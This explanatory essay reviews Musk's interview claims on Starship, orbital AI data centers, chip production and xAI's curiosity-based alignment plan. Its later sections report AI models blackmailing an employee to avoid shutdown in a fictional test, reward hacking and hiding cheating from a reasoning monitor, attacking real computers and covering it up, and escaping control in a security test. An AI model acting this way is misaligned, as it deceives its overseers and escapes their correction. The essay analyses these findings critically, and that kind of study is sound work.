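### Starship's flights in 2026

SpaceX flew Starship four times between January and November 2026, roughly seven to nine weeks apart. The first flight, on 22 May, introduced a new version of the rocket. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, and others did not run properly during the booster's attempted return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises "epic" Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). On 24 July the booster came down on target but hit the sea hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks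 up mostly successful test flight* (2026). Starship first reached orbit on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026), and the November flight ended with the catch.

Four flights in 2026 was a good year for a test program, but to reach 10,000 in 2031, SpaceX would have to double its launch rate about every five months for five years. Falcon 9 went from about 25 launches in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling about every 22 months, and no other rocket has flown so often. Starship's launch rate will probably grow faster than that at first, because it is starting from almost nothing. But it would have to keep growing several times faster than Falcon 9's did, long after passing Falcon 9's record.

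### The satellites

In June 2026, shortly before the share sale, Musk presented AI1, SpaceX's first design for an orbital data center. With its panels open, it is 20 meters tall and 70 meters wide, wider than a Boeing 747-8, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) reports that it has a liquid-cooled radiator and 150 kilowatts of computing power. That article's headline is wrong, because SpaceX had shown the design but had not launched the satellite.

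Launching 100 gigawatts a year would take about 670,000 satellites at 150 kilowatts each, or about 830,000 if they averaged 120 kilowatts in use. SpaceX would have to finish one every 38 to 47 seconds, day and night. It launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, according to Forethought, and no company makes more.

AI1 also makes Musk's weight assumption look doubtful. At 100 kilowatts per ton, an AI1 would weigh 1.5 tons. The Starlink satellites that Starship now carries are designed to weigh about two tons, and they have no data center.

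SpaceX's permission, which it applied for in early 2026, is for a million data-center satellites. A million AI1s, its first-generation satellites, would supply only 150 gigawatts, less than Musk wants to launch in a single year. If each satellite lasts five years, as Forethought assumes, SpaceX would replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit, or 30 gigawatts a year. To reach a few hundred gigawatts a year, it would need much bigger satellites or permission for many more. Bigger ones are quite likely, since AI1 is only the first generation. But the first launch is planned for late 2027, which leaves SpaceX a little over three years to go from one satellite to hundreds of thousands a year.

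### A million wafers a month

Solar cells are probably Musk's smallest obstacle, because Chinese factories already make several hundred gigawatts of them a year. He said chips would be the limit in three to four years, and Forethought also thinks chip production may be the limit by the time Starship is ready.

He assumed one kilowatt for each full-reticle chip, the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so 100 gigawatts would require 100 million chips. About 60 fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. If 60% of them work, each wafer yields 36 usable chips, and SpaceX would need 2.8 million wafers a year, or about 230,000 a month.

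Patel also did this calculation and got "millions of wafers a month", but he seems to have mixed up months and years. Musk agreed that it could be "north of a million" and added that the factory would also have to make memory. With memory included, his figure is about right. Nvidia's recent designs use four stacks of memory per full-size chip, with twelve layers in each stack, so 100 million chips need 4.8 billion layers. About 580 layers fit on a wafer. If 65% of them end up in working stacks, the memory alone takes about a million wafers a month.

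The chip industry makes far too few chips for this. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, put its 2024 capacity at about 17 million wafers, or 1.4 million a month, but most of that is on older processes that can't make AI chips. Outside estimates put the output of its advanced lines at a few hundred thousand wafers a month, so the logic chips for 100 gigawatts would take a large part of that output. The memory would take more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of working memory.

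This bears out one of Musk's better judgments in the interview. He said memory was his "biggest concern" because he could see a clearer path to making enough logic chips than to making enough memory. Mowshowitz quotes the remark, including Musk's joke about a castaway who writes "DDR RAM" in the sand to attract ships, but doesn't comment on it.

### The TeraFab

Musk's solution is to build his own chip factory, or "fab". Mowshowitz replies that Musk admits he has "no idea how to build a fab" but has learned from his career that he can just build things, such as copies of TSMC and of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Musk's actual words were "I don't know how to build a fab yet. I'll figure it out." When Collison asked whether he would make ASML's machines, Musk said he didn't know yet. He planned to buy equipment from the usual suppliers, use it in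 unconventional ways to reach a larger scale, and modify it later.

Near the end of the interview, Musk gave a fuller answer. He would build "a little fab", make his mistakes there and then build a big one, though he conceded that "we could just flounder in failure". Mowshowitz reduces this to a line about making small ones and then big ones, or maybe not, and puts it right after his notes on chip design, so a reader could easily think it was about chips. Starting small is a sensible way to learn a difficult trade, and Musk was not claiming that he can just build things, since he said he might fail.

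Still, Musk did not really answer the interviewers' doubts. Patel asked how he would replace the knowledge of thousands of specialists in Taiwan who know the right settings for every tool. Musk replied that most of them don't have PhDs, which may be true but doesn't make the knowledge easier to acquire. Collison asked whether it worried him that China had failed to match TSMC. Musk said China's real problem was that it could not buy ASML's machines. He can buy them, but ASML sells only about 50 of the relevant type a year, and making a million advanced logic wafers a month would require well over a hundred. TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers are competing for the same machines.

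SpaceX and Tesla are now building the factory as a joint venture. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the planned size at 100 million square feet and the initial investment at $16.8 billion. Builders in Texas had poured concrete foundations by late September 2026, according to Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that in October Musk set 2028 as the target for volume production and called the schedule "very aggressive". The eventual goal is a terawatt of computing a year.

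Musk's own account suggests that this is too fast. He told Patel and Collison that TSMC and Samsung need five years to build a factory, start production and reach high volume at a good yield, and both companies have done it many times. Five years from the pouring of the foundations is autumn 2031, after his deadline for launching a few hundred gigawatts a year. The money announced so far is also too little. In 2025 TSMC put the cost of its Arizona complex, including six chip factories, at $165 billion, so $16.8 billion might pay for one advanced factory. That factory would be useful for learning from mistakes, but it would not produce a million wafers a month.

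### Forethought's slow and fast scenarios

Forethought gives a cautious forecast and an optimistic one for computing in orbit, and warns that both are especially uncertain.

In the slow scenario, SpaceX does not achieve rapid reuse until the middle of 2030. By 2031 it has 18 ships that can each fly once every six days, so they make 1,095 launches that year and put about 4 gigawatts in orbit. Forethought compares this with forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030.

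In the fast scenario, Starship deploys Starlink satellites in 2026 and achieves rapid reuse in 2027. SpaceX adds two factories by the end of 2027 and has at least 48 ships by early 2028. Each ship flies about once a day, for a total of more than 10,000 launches that year. By the end of 2030, up to 100 gigawatts of computing is running in orbit.

SpaceX has kept to the start of the fast scenario, since Starship began deploying Starlink satellites in 2026. The next step is much harder, because SpaceX would have to go from catching one ship in November 2026 to flying ships every day or so about a year later. Even this scenario puts only 100 gigawatts in orbit in total after several years of launches, while Musk expected a few hundred gigawatts to be launched in a single year. It also assumes the chips will be available. If forecasts for data centers on Earth are right, 100 gigawatts in orbit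 would require either about twice as many chips as the industry expects to make or diverting a large number of chips from those data centers.

Forethought leaves out the possibility that AI transforms the economy by then, which Musk expects. He told Patel and Collison that building AI in space would require humanoid robots. If robots could soon build rockets and chip factories with little human help, growth that now looks impossible might happen. But the same robots could build power plants and data centers on Earth, which would weaken Musk's reason for going to orbit. Even allowing for such robots, the chance that SpaceX launches a few hundred gigawatts of AI in the year to February 2031 is probably below 1%. Launching a few gigawatts that year would still be a success, though far short of Musk's forecast. Mowshowitz was right not to believe the forecast, and he could have shown why with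 simple arithmetic on Musk's figures.

### The launcher on the Moon

Musk wants to go beyond a terawatt a year by making satellites on the Moon. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, he said, so factories there could make solar cells from it and radiators from lunar aluminum. The chips, which are light, could come from Earth at first. A mass driver, a long electromagnetic track, would launch the satellites at 2.5 kilometers per second. He spoke of launching a billion or ten billion tons a year. At 100 kilowatts per ton, ten billion tons comes to 1,000 terawatts. Accelerating that much mass each year would take about a terawatt of continuous power, twice the average electricity use of the United States.

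None of this affects the forecast for 2031. Musk has said that SpaceX could build a self-growing city on the Moon in less than ten years, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, so even by his own estimate his Moon plans may come after 2031. The space journalist Leonard David notes that many details of the launcher remain unclear.

Collison asked whether the idea came from science fiction. Musk named Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which settlers on the Moon rebel against Earth. Collison pointed out that they use the launcher to attack Earth, and Musk preferred to say that they "assert their independence". Collison then asked what Musk planned to do with his launcher. Musk answered with more of the plot, saying that Earth's government disagreed, so the settlers "lobbed things until Earth government agreed".

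Mowshowitz finds this alarming. He notes sarcastically that the rebels are the good guys in Heinlein's novel, so there is nothing to worry about. He is also surprised that Musk raised the military use, but Musk named the novel and it was Collison who brought up the attack. Earlier in the interview, Musk had said that he mainly wanted to watch the machine work. He was probably joking about the novel, but it was still a poor answer to a direct question about a machine that could be used as a weapon.

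Mowshowitz took some comfort from Claude's answer, which he attributed to physics, but an object falling from the Moon's distance reaches the Earth at about 11 kilometers per second, with roughly 14 times the energy of the same mass of TNT. The better objections are practical. The journey takes days, so the target would have time to respond, and an enemy could destroy the launcher because it is a large fixed site.

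At least one policy group, the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, takes the danger seriously. David quotes its May 2026 report, *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers*, as calling mass drivers "inherently dual use" and describing them as large electric cannons. The report notes that only certain parts of the Moon suit launches toward Earth. It warns that China could take control of these places first, and it urges the United States to establish a permanent presence there.

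The LessWrong reader who disagreed with Claude's answer later made the case in a full post, *lunar bombardment of earth is practical*. It argues that earlier analyses wrongly assumed a mass driver, which is heavy and expensive, when a simpler launcher could do the job with far less equipment. It also argues that an attacker could prepare in advance instead of depending on the launcher during a war, which would weaken the objection that an enemy could destroy the site. The calculations are rough, and nobody has built any of the machinery on the Moon. The post partly supports Claude on the narrow question, because it agrees that a mass driver would be a clumsy weapon. If its argument is right, the danger would come from any large industrial base on the Moon, whether or not Musk builds a mass driver.

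## Whether an AI that wants to understand the universe would keep humans around

Musk wants a colony on Mars so that civilization can survive a disaster on Earth. Patel asked how that would help if the disaster were AI, since Grok would be on the ship too. In Patel's transcript, Musk answers that he is "not sure AI is the main risk" he worries about and that the important thing is consciousness. He expected AI to exceed all human intelligence combined in five or six years, and he thought humans would one day have less than 1% of all intelligence. He still thought this could go well for them if the AI had the right aim.

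He gave his reasons in pieces over about ten minutes. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. Humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.
2. Their future therefore depends on whether the AI has good values.
3. The best value to give it is xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe.
4. An AI with that aim has to seek the truth, be curious about everything, stay in existence, and increase the amount and variety of intelligence.
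5. A curious AI would rather see how humanity develops than lose it.
6. An AI that keeps to the mission will therefore preserve humanity and help it expand.

Humans come up only near the end of the argument. An AI could seek the truth, continue to exist and multiply intelligence in a universe without people, so the case for keeping humans around depends entirely on the claim that a curious AI would want to watch them.

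### The same plan in 2023

Musk made a similar case when he launched xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous opposite of Nintendo's hero Luigi. The idea is that an AI taught to be good also learns what being bad would involve, and can switch from one to the other.

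Scott Alexander replied within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the plan but thought it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the principles and then run simulations that use few resources. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but they went back to other experiments once they found out.

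Alexander's other objection was about training. Developers shape an AI largely by rewarding certain behavior, a method called reinforcement learning, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behavior. An AI that explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune looks curious in the way Musk wants, but it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the surest way to do that would be to empty it. Alexander thought developers should first learn to build AI that follows orders. Its owner could then tell it to try being curious, and tell it to stop if it started cutting people up.

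Mowshowitz was less impressed by the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and it had become difficult to get it to praise him. If the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer dull moon rocks to people.

One of Alexander's worries has not come true. He doubted that a curious AI would be useful for office work, which would leave xAI with few chances to test its methods before the stakes were high. xAI instead built an ordinary assistant and now hopes to sell digital office workers. But most of Grok's training rewards it for completing tasks, so if its goals come from its training, they may have little to do with xAI's mission of understanding the universe.

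### Does understanding need people?

Mowshowitz's first objection is that "understand the universe" is ambiguous about who has to do the understanding. The goal requires humans only if they are the ones who must understand. The objection is correct, and Musk could have answered it by saying that humans must. Instead, he told Patel that understanding requires intelligence and probably consciousness, and he expects AI to have nearly all of the intelligence. Mowshowitz points out that Musk talks as if AI will have consciousness as well.

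Musk also said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz replies that this is easiest to predict if the answer is "nowhere". More generally, an AI can make the universe easier to understand by making it simpler.

Whether that follows depends on how the AI's understanding is scored, a problem researchers have run into when trying to build curiosity into small programs. A program rewarded for correct predictions does best in a dark room where nothing happens, while one rewarded for prediction errors may get stuck watching television static, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities saw this happen in 2018, when they put a television in a virtual maze. Alexander raised the same problem when he warned that random noise is more complex than people.

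The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a better rule, which rewards improvement:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

The AI gets no reward from the dark room, because the error is near zero both times, or from static, because the error stays high. People are complicated but partly predictable, so studying them would bring a large reward. This is probably the best version of Musk's idea, and it answers Mowshowitz's point about "nowhere", since an AI learns nothing from an empty planet. However, the reward shrinks as the AI learns, as happened with the rats. People would keep producing some surprises, but they would survive only if they always taught the AI more than anything it could put in their place.

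Mowshowitz also objects that Musk keeps changing the goal. Musk starts with understanding, moves to being curious about all things, and ends with what is interesting to watch. An AI could have one of these goals without the others. If it needs curiosity only as a means to understanding, it will be curious about whatever helps most, which could be black holes. Musk's argument works only if the AI finds people interesting for their own sake, and nothing in the mission to understand the universe ensures that it will.

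Mowshowitz takes a warning from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer calculates that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. The choice is a good one because Musk takes the mission partly from that book. In a *Tablet* magazine interview published on 1 December 2026, he said that reading Adams as a boy had pulled him out of a gloom brought on by Schopenhauer and Nietzsche, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He learned from the book that the hard part is finding the right question, and concluded that people should expand consciousness until they can ask it. But in the novel, more intelligent beings built Earth as a computer to find the question, with humans as part of the machinery, and another species demolishes it to make way for a bypass.

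### More interesting than rocks

When Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered, "But we're more interesting than rocks." Patel said they might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk conceded that robots will do most of the colonizing of the galaxy, but argued that one more copy of the same robot adds very little. If the AI eliminated humanity, he argued, it would gain a tiny number of extra robots and lose all the information humanity carries, including how humanity would have developed.

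Mowshowitz replies that Musk has to think about maximization instead of comparing humanity with trivial alternatives. To see the difference, suppose an AI scores each possible use of the Earth by how interesting it would be.

| Use of the Earth | Score |
|---|---|
| Bare rock | 1 |
| One more robot factory like a million others | 2 |
| Humanity left to itself | 50 |
| Humanity rearranged to hold the AI's attention | 80 |
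| New kinds of minds, designed to be surprising | 200 |

Musk compares humanity's score of 50 with scores of 1 and 2, which it easily beats. An AI that wants the highest score would consider the whole column and pick 200. If it couldn't make new minds, it would pick 80, and Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy that kind of attention. He also asks why the AI wouldn't make the robots different from each other if identical ones are dull, a question Musk did not answer.

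Musk's point about lost information is better. If the scores included a penalty of, say, 160 for ending the only human history, the new minds would drop to 40 and humanity would score higher. But an AI could reduce the penalty by scanning people and keeping records before replacing them, and the penalty would shrink further as the AI learned what people had to teach. For Musk to be right, the original humans must have some value to the AI that no copy, record or simulation could match. People do value originals that way, but Musk hasn't said why wanting to understand the universe would make an AI do so.

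Patel had pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees expand. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. This is a fair point against the view that a more intelligent species always destroys a weaker one, although chimpanzees are endangered and their numbers are falling. It gives less support to his own argument that an AI curious about the universe would keep humans around, because curiosity also led researchers to put chimpanzees in laboratories. American researchers used them in medical experiments until the government ended its support in 2015. Some scientists, such as Jane Goodall, were curious about how chimpanzees live when left alone, and worked to protect them. But most of the case for the reserves came from people who cared about the animals, whether or not they could still learn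 from them.

In the *Tablet* interview, Huxiu reports, Musk suggested that an AI could instead aim to maximize the total freedom of action of all humanity, and that ideally it would act as humanity's guardian. This answers much of what Mowshowitz and Patel said, because the goal can't be met without people. But like other goals that maximize a total, it could lead the AI to take freedom from some people to give more to others, or to create a huge number of people with very little each. It also fits badly with Musk's belief that humans will lose control, because freedom of action for all humanity would presumably include being able to switch the AI off.

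### Instrumental convergence

Mowshowitz says that Musk has to explain why his solution "works better than instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AIs with very different final goals, such as curing cancer and making paper clips, would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI can't reach its goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal, and it can reach nearly any goal more easily with more energy, materials and computing power. So it has reason to resist interference and gather resources.

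An AI that wants to understand the universe would want telescopes, particle accelerators and enormous computers. People use land and energy that it could use for these, and they might try to stop it. That would give it a reason to push them aside even if it found them interesting and didn't dislike them.

Musk uses the same kind of reasoning but stops at the consequences he likes and doesn't draw this conclusion. "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist," he told Patel, so an AI with xAI's mission should want intelligence to last longer and grow. This is instrumental convergence, in which survival and growth follow from an unrelated aim.

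Musk's remark about how few extra robots the AI would gain is a partial answer. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. It would need to care about people only slightly to do so, but Musk's argument hasn't shown that it would care even that much. Leaving the Earth alone would also be a substantial sacrifice at first, when all the AI's power plants and factories were still here.

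Current models sometimes reason in the way the argument predicts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that Anthropic had placed in a fictional company with the goal of serving American interests. The model learned that an employee who was having an affair was about to shut it down. It reasoned that it could not serve American interests if it was shut down, and decided to use the affair as leverage. Kutasov and colleagues offer a less alarming explanation than a drive for survival: they think the safety training had left gaps, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its training text, including a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

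The argument is strongest for an AI that pursues a single goal without limit, and today's models don't clearly do that. Mowshowitz suspects that Musk goes wrong because he is used to goals that work as rules of thumb. SpaceX engineers working toward Mars know without being told that they shouldn't rob a bank to fund the trip. Models trained on human writing pick up a lot of this unspoken knowledge, so Musk's way of setting goals may suit them better than Mowshowitz allows. But then the AI would keep humans around mostly because it had absorbed ordinary human decency, rather than because it wanted to understand the universe.

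### Honest physicists and bad governments

Musk said that an AI must be rigorously truth-seeking to discover new physics, and that xAI should make sure Grok says things that are "correct, not politically correct". Mowshowitz tells his readers to imagine his response and assume he has given it. Patel did spell out an objection, arguing that because Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics, a mind can be honest about nature and still be one that nobody should want to become more powerful.

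Musk answered that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He said that Nazi Germany had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for saying he wanted to go to the Moon rather than make weapons, then spared him at the last minute. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in March 1944, after informers reported that he and some colleagues had talked about preferring to build spaceships and had doubted that Germany would win. He might have faced a death sentence, but no court ever tried him. His military superior got him out after about two weeks because the V-2 missile program needed him. Von Braun had worked on rockets for the German army since 1932 and was an SS officer, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died in the complex where they built his missile.

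Patel was also wrong to call Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Heisenberg never joined the party, and in 1937 an SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics. But he stayed in Germany and led much of its wartime nuclear fission research, and historians still argue about how hard he tried to build a bomb. Pascual Jordan would have been a better example. He helped Heisenberg and Max Born create quantum mechanics, joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and continued to defend modern physics against Nazis who called it Jewish.

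Musk's reply doesn't answer Patel's point, because even if von Braun privately dreamed of the Moon, his missiles still landed on London and Antwerp. Mowshowitz sees this and remarks that alignment prospects at xAI don't look good. But he overstates what Musk said about scientists like von Braun. He paraphrases Musk as asking how else they were supposed to do physics, and omits Musk's condition that they were in a system they couldn't escape. His takeaway about Musk's "interesting views" on working with evil governments seems to rest mainly on this exchange, which is weak evidence for it.

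### AI that cheats its tests

Patel then turned to reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward without doing what its trainers wanted. A model rewarded for passing a software test may delete the test. Humans can catch that now, he said, but they won't be able to check a future model's design for a SpaceX engine, and training could reward the model for lying about the design.

Musk replied, "Reality is the best verifier." He said engineers will build what the AI designs and see whether it works, and nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. Musk said that humans fool each other all the time.

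Physical tests protect against some kinds of cheating, because an engine that explodes has failed whatever the AI reports. But a test only covers what the engineers thought to measure, so an engine could run perfectly throughout its test and still have a flaw that appears a year later. Physical tests also don't show whether the AI's purpose was good, and a successful break-in would pass Musk's test because it works in the real world. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked the computers of real people and organizations, and have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

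### The debugger and the Most Forbidden Technique

When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk said it was building ways to look inside the mind of an AI, and praised Anthropic's work on this. He wants a "debugger" that can trace a mistake or an attempt to deceive down to single neurons if necessary, then find the stage of training that caused it. He compared this to stepping through an ordinary program to find a line that has one equals sign instead of two.

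Mowshowitz comments that Musk "seems to want to use The Most Forbidden Technique", Mowshowitz's name for training a model against the tool that reads its thoughts. If developers penalize a model each time a detector finds deceptive thoughts, the model can avoid the penalty by not being deceptive or by deceiving in a way the detector misses. Training rewards both equally, so the developers may end up with a model that still deceives them and a detector that no longer works. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried something like this with a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about cheating in its reasoning. When they penalized the incriminating thoughts, the model stopped writing them down and in many cases went on cheating.

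Musk didn't propose this. He wants to find out whether an error came from the data or from a faulty reward, and a developer who finds a faulty reward can repair it without involving the detector. He also didn't say what xAI would do after finding a bug. If xAI kept retraining Grok until the debugger showed nothing wrong, that would be a slow version of the forbidden technique. Mowshowitz has identified a real danger, but the transcript doesn't support his guess about what Musk wants.

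Musk's idea of a debugger turned out to describe fairly well where the field was going. Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic interpretability team that studies what happens inside models, reports that it now works on tracing the root causes of bad behavior and catching bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words. Catching unspoken intentions has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behavior in a model.

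But the comparison with ordinary programs is too hopeful, because nobody can read a large model the way a programmer can read every line of a program. Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to narrower practical problems, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Removing a fault may also be harder than finding it. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

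### HAL and the Culture

Musk thinks an AI forced to say things it doesn't believe could "go insane and do terrible things". He said the central lesson of *2001: A Space Odyssey* may be that people should not make AI lie. In his account, the ship's computer, HAL, had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith without letting them know about it, and concluded that it had to take them there dead. Mowshowitz is baffled by this moral and thinks the story is about an AI that does what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted.

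Arthur C. Clarke's novels support Musk. In *2001*, Clarke attributes HAL's breakdown to the conflict between telling the truth and concealing the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL's designer gives the same diagnosis in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*. But Musk leaves out that HAL turns to murder after the astronauts talk about disconnecting it, and that it means to carry on with the mission alone. So Clarke also wrote an early story about instrumental convergence, which is closer to Mowshowitz's concerns than the lesson he drew.

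Some experimental evidence supports Musk's fear. In 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious responses in conversations unrelated to code. But this is evidence about training a model to deceive people in general, and most political caution in chatbots is much milder.

As a model for a good future, Musk pointed to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a rich interstellar society run by benevolent AIs called Minds. Mowshowitz calls it "a pretty dystopian outcome", saying that the humans reliably kill themselves after fairly short lives and that hardly any of them matter. Banks wrote in an essay that people in the Culture usually live for three and a half to four centuries. They could live much longer, but most choose to die because they feel that death gives life a shape. Their lives are short only compared with immortality,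 which few readers would guess from Mowshowitz's description. His complaint that hardly any humans matter is better supported, since the Minds make nearly every important decision. Banks thought of the Culture as a utopia, but some of his characters object to the Minds' power too.

Mowshowitz also says the Culture is "not an equilibrium", without explaining why. He presumably means that nothing in the books forces the Minds to go on looking after people. Banks answers this in *Look to Windward*, though not in a way that helps Musk. AIs built without any of their makers' values leave the material universe as soon as they can, while the Minds stay because the Culture gave them some of its own character.

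### Whether training can instill the value

Musk said he would tell Grok to remember who its "daddy" is and to expand human consciousness. Mowshowitz calls this "profoundly unserious" and says it confuses at least three philosophical systems, which he doesn't name. Read as a joking description of a method, Musk's remark is closer to current practice than Mowshowitz suggests, because telling a model at length what it should value, and why, does change how it behaves.

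Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to stop an older Claude model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas like the one with the affair. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%, but when the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. They also trained it on conversations in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This worked as well as their largest set of direct examples with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

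This is mildly encouraging for Musk's hope that a value will carry over if it is fundamental to how an AI is made. But Kutasov and colleagues taught the model broad ethical principles, including respect for human oversight, while Musk wants to avoid having to choose a morality. Their results don't suggest that a model taught to be curious would become kind. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat its tests, which was Patel's main concern. Even after training, models gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs and about their own, so a model may learn to describe its official values without fully adopting them.

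Other recent work supports Alexander's warning that the same rewarded behavior can hide different goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the final stage of training. Two models given identical final training could end up with different values, depending on what they had read. Developers therefore have more ways to influence a model's goals than Alexander described in 2023.

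Researchers disagree about how far the progress goes. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best fixes carried over to a test the agents hadn't trained on and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure those failures. Nobody has a test for whether an AI far more intelligent than people would still want them around, and Musk's plan depends on a value that lasts until AI is that intelligent.

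### The simulation

Musk also theorizes that the most interesting outcome is the most likely. He argues that if the universe is one of many computer simulations, whoever runs them will switch off the boring ones, so only interesting ones survive. He added that the simulators seem to like irony, giving as examples that OpenAI is closed, Stability AI is unstable, and Anthropic might turn out "misanthropic". He said he chose the name X partly because nobody can invert it.

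Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that could run them choose to, or people like us are almost certainly simulated. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2001 that anyone who might be in a simulation should try to be entertaining. Musk's theory is therefore less eccentric than it sounds, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Even if dull simulations end early, the most interesting next event isn't necessarily the most likely one, just as a television series can run for years without every episode being the most exciting one possible. The theory also offers little comfort about AI, because it would be both interesting and ironic if an AI destroyed humanity after its maker promised it would find humans fascinating.

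Mowshowitz answers that people should act as if they are not in a simulation, because their decisions matter mostly in worlds that aren't simulated. Suppose there is one real Musk and a thousand simulated ones, who think alike and so make the same choice. Any one of them is almost certainly simulated. But if each simulation models only Musk in detail, the choice affects a thousand people inside simulations and eight billion outside, so they should all choose what is best for the real world. The argument is weaker if each simulation contains billions of people with real feelings, because most of the people affected would then be simulated. Mowshowitz allows that something could outweigh his argument, though he thinks it would take a lot.

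He also worries that Musk lets the theory affect his decisions. The remark about X is some evidence of this, though much of the exchange was joking. Collison, for example, said that the world had been "renewed for the next season".

### Losing control, and building it anyway

Mowshowitz gives Musk "a lot of credit" for admitting that humans will lose control. Musk bases this mostly on the gap in intelligence, and he made the same case to *The Economist* in July 2026. According to Zhao's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of that interview, Musk said humans were unlikely to still be in charge in ten years and that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because chimpanzees didn't design humans or choose what humans would learn. Alexander's plan for obedient AI depends on that difference.

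Mowshowitz objects that Musk says this and builds the AI anyway. He thinks Musk is pro-human in theory, but in practice is "paving the way for a non-human future". His conclusion that Musk would be content with such a future is harsher than the transcript supports. Musk told Patel that he is "very pro-human" and wants humans to be "along for the ride". In the *Tablet* interview, Musk again described falling out over this question with Google's cofounder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI would do to people. He also said he had started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Later in his post, Mowshowitz grants that Musk would prefer humans to survive.

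Musk defended his plan by saying that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying to give Grok the mission is better than not trying. This is true if the alternative is an AI with no particular values, but xAI could also train Grok to accept human correction or to care about people directly, and Musk didn't compare his plan with either. Musk could also stop building AI, but in July he told *The Economist* that he couldn't halt its development even if he wanted to, so he would rather be involved. He didn't dispute a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity, and he said he would board a rocket with the same chance of exploding, though a rocket passenger risks only his own life. According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he recorded the *Economist* interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced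 models had escaped control during a security test and hacked a start-up.

Musk may also want to see what happens. In July 2025 he said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would want to be alive to see it even if it weren't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

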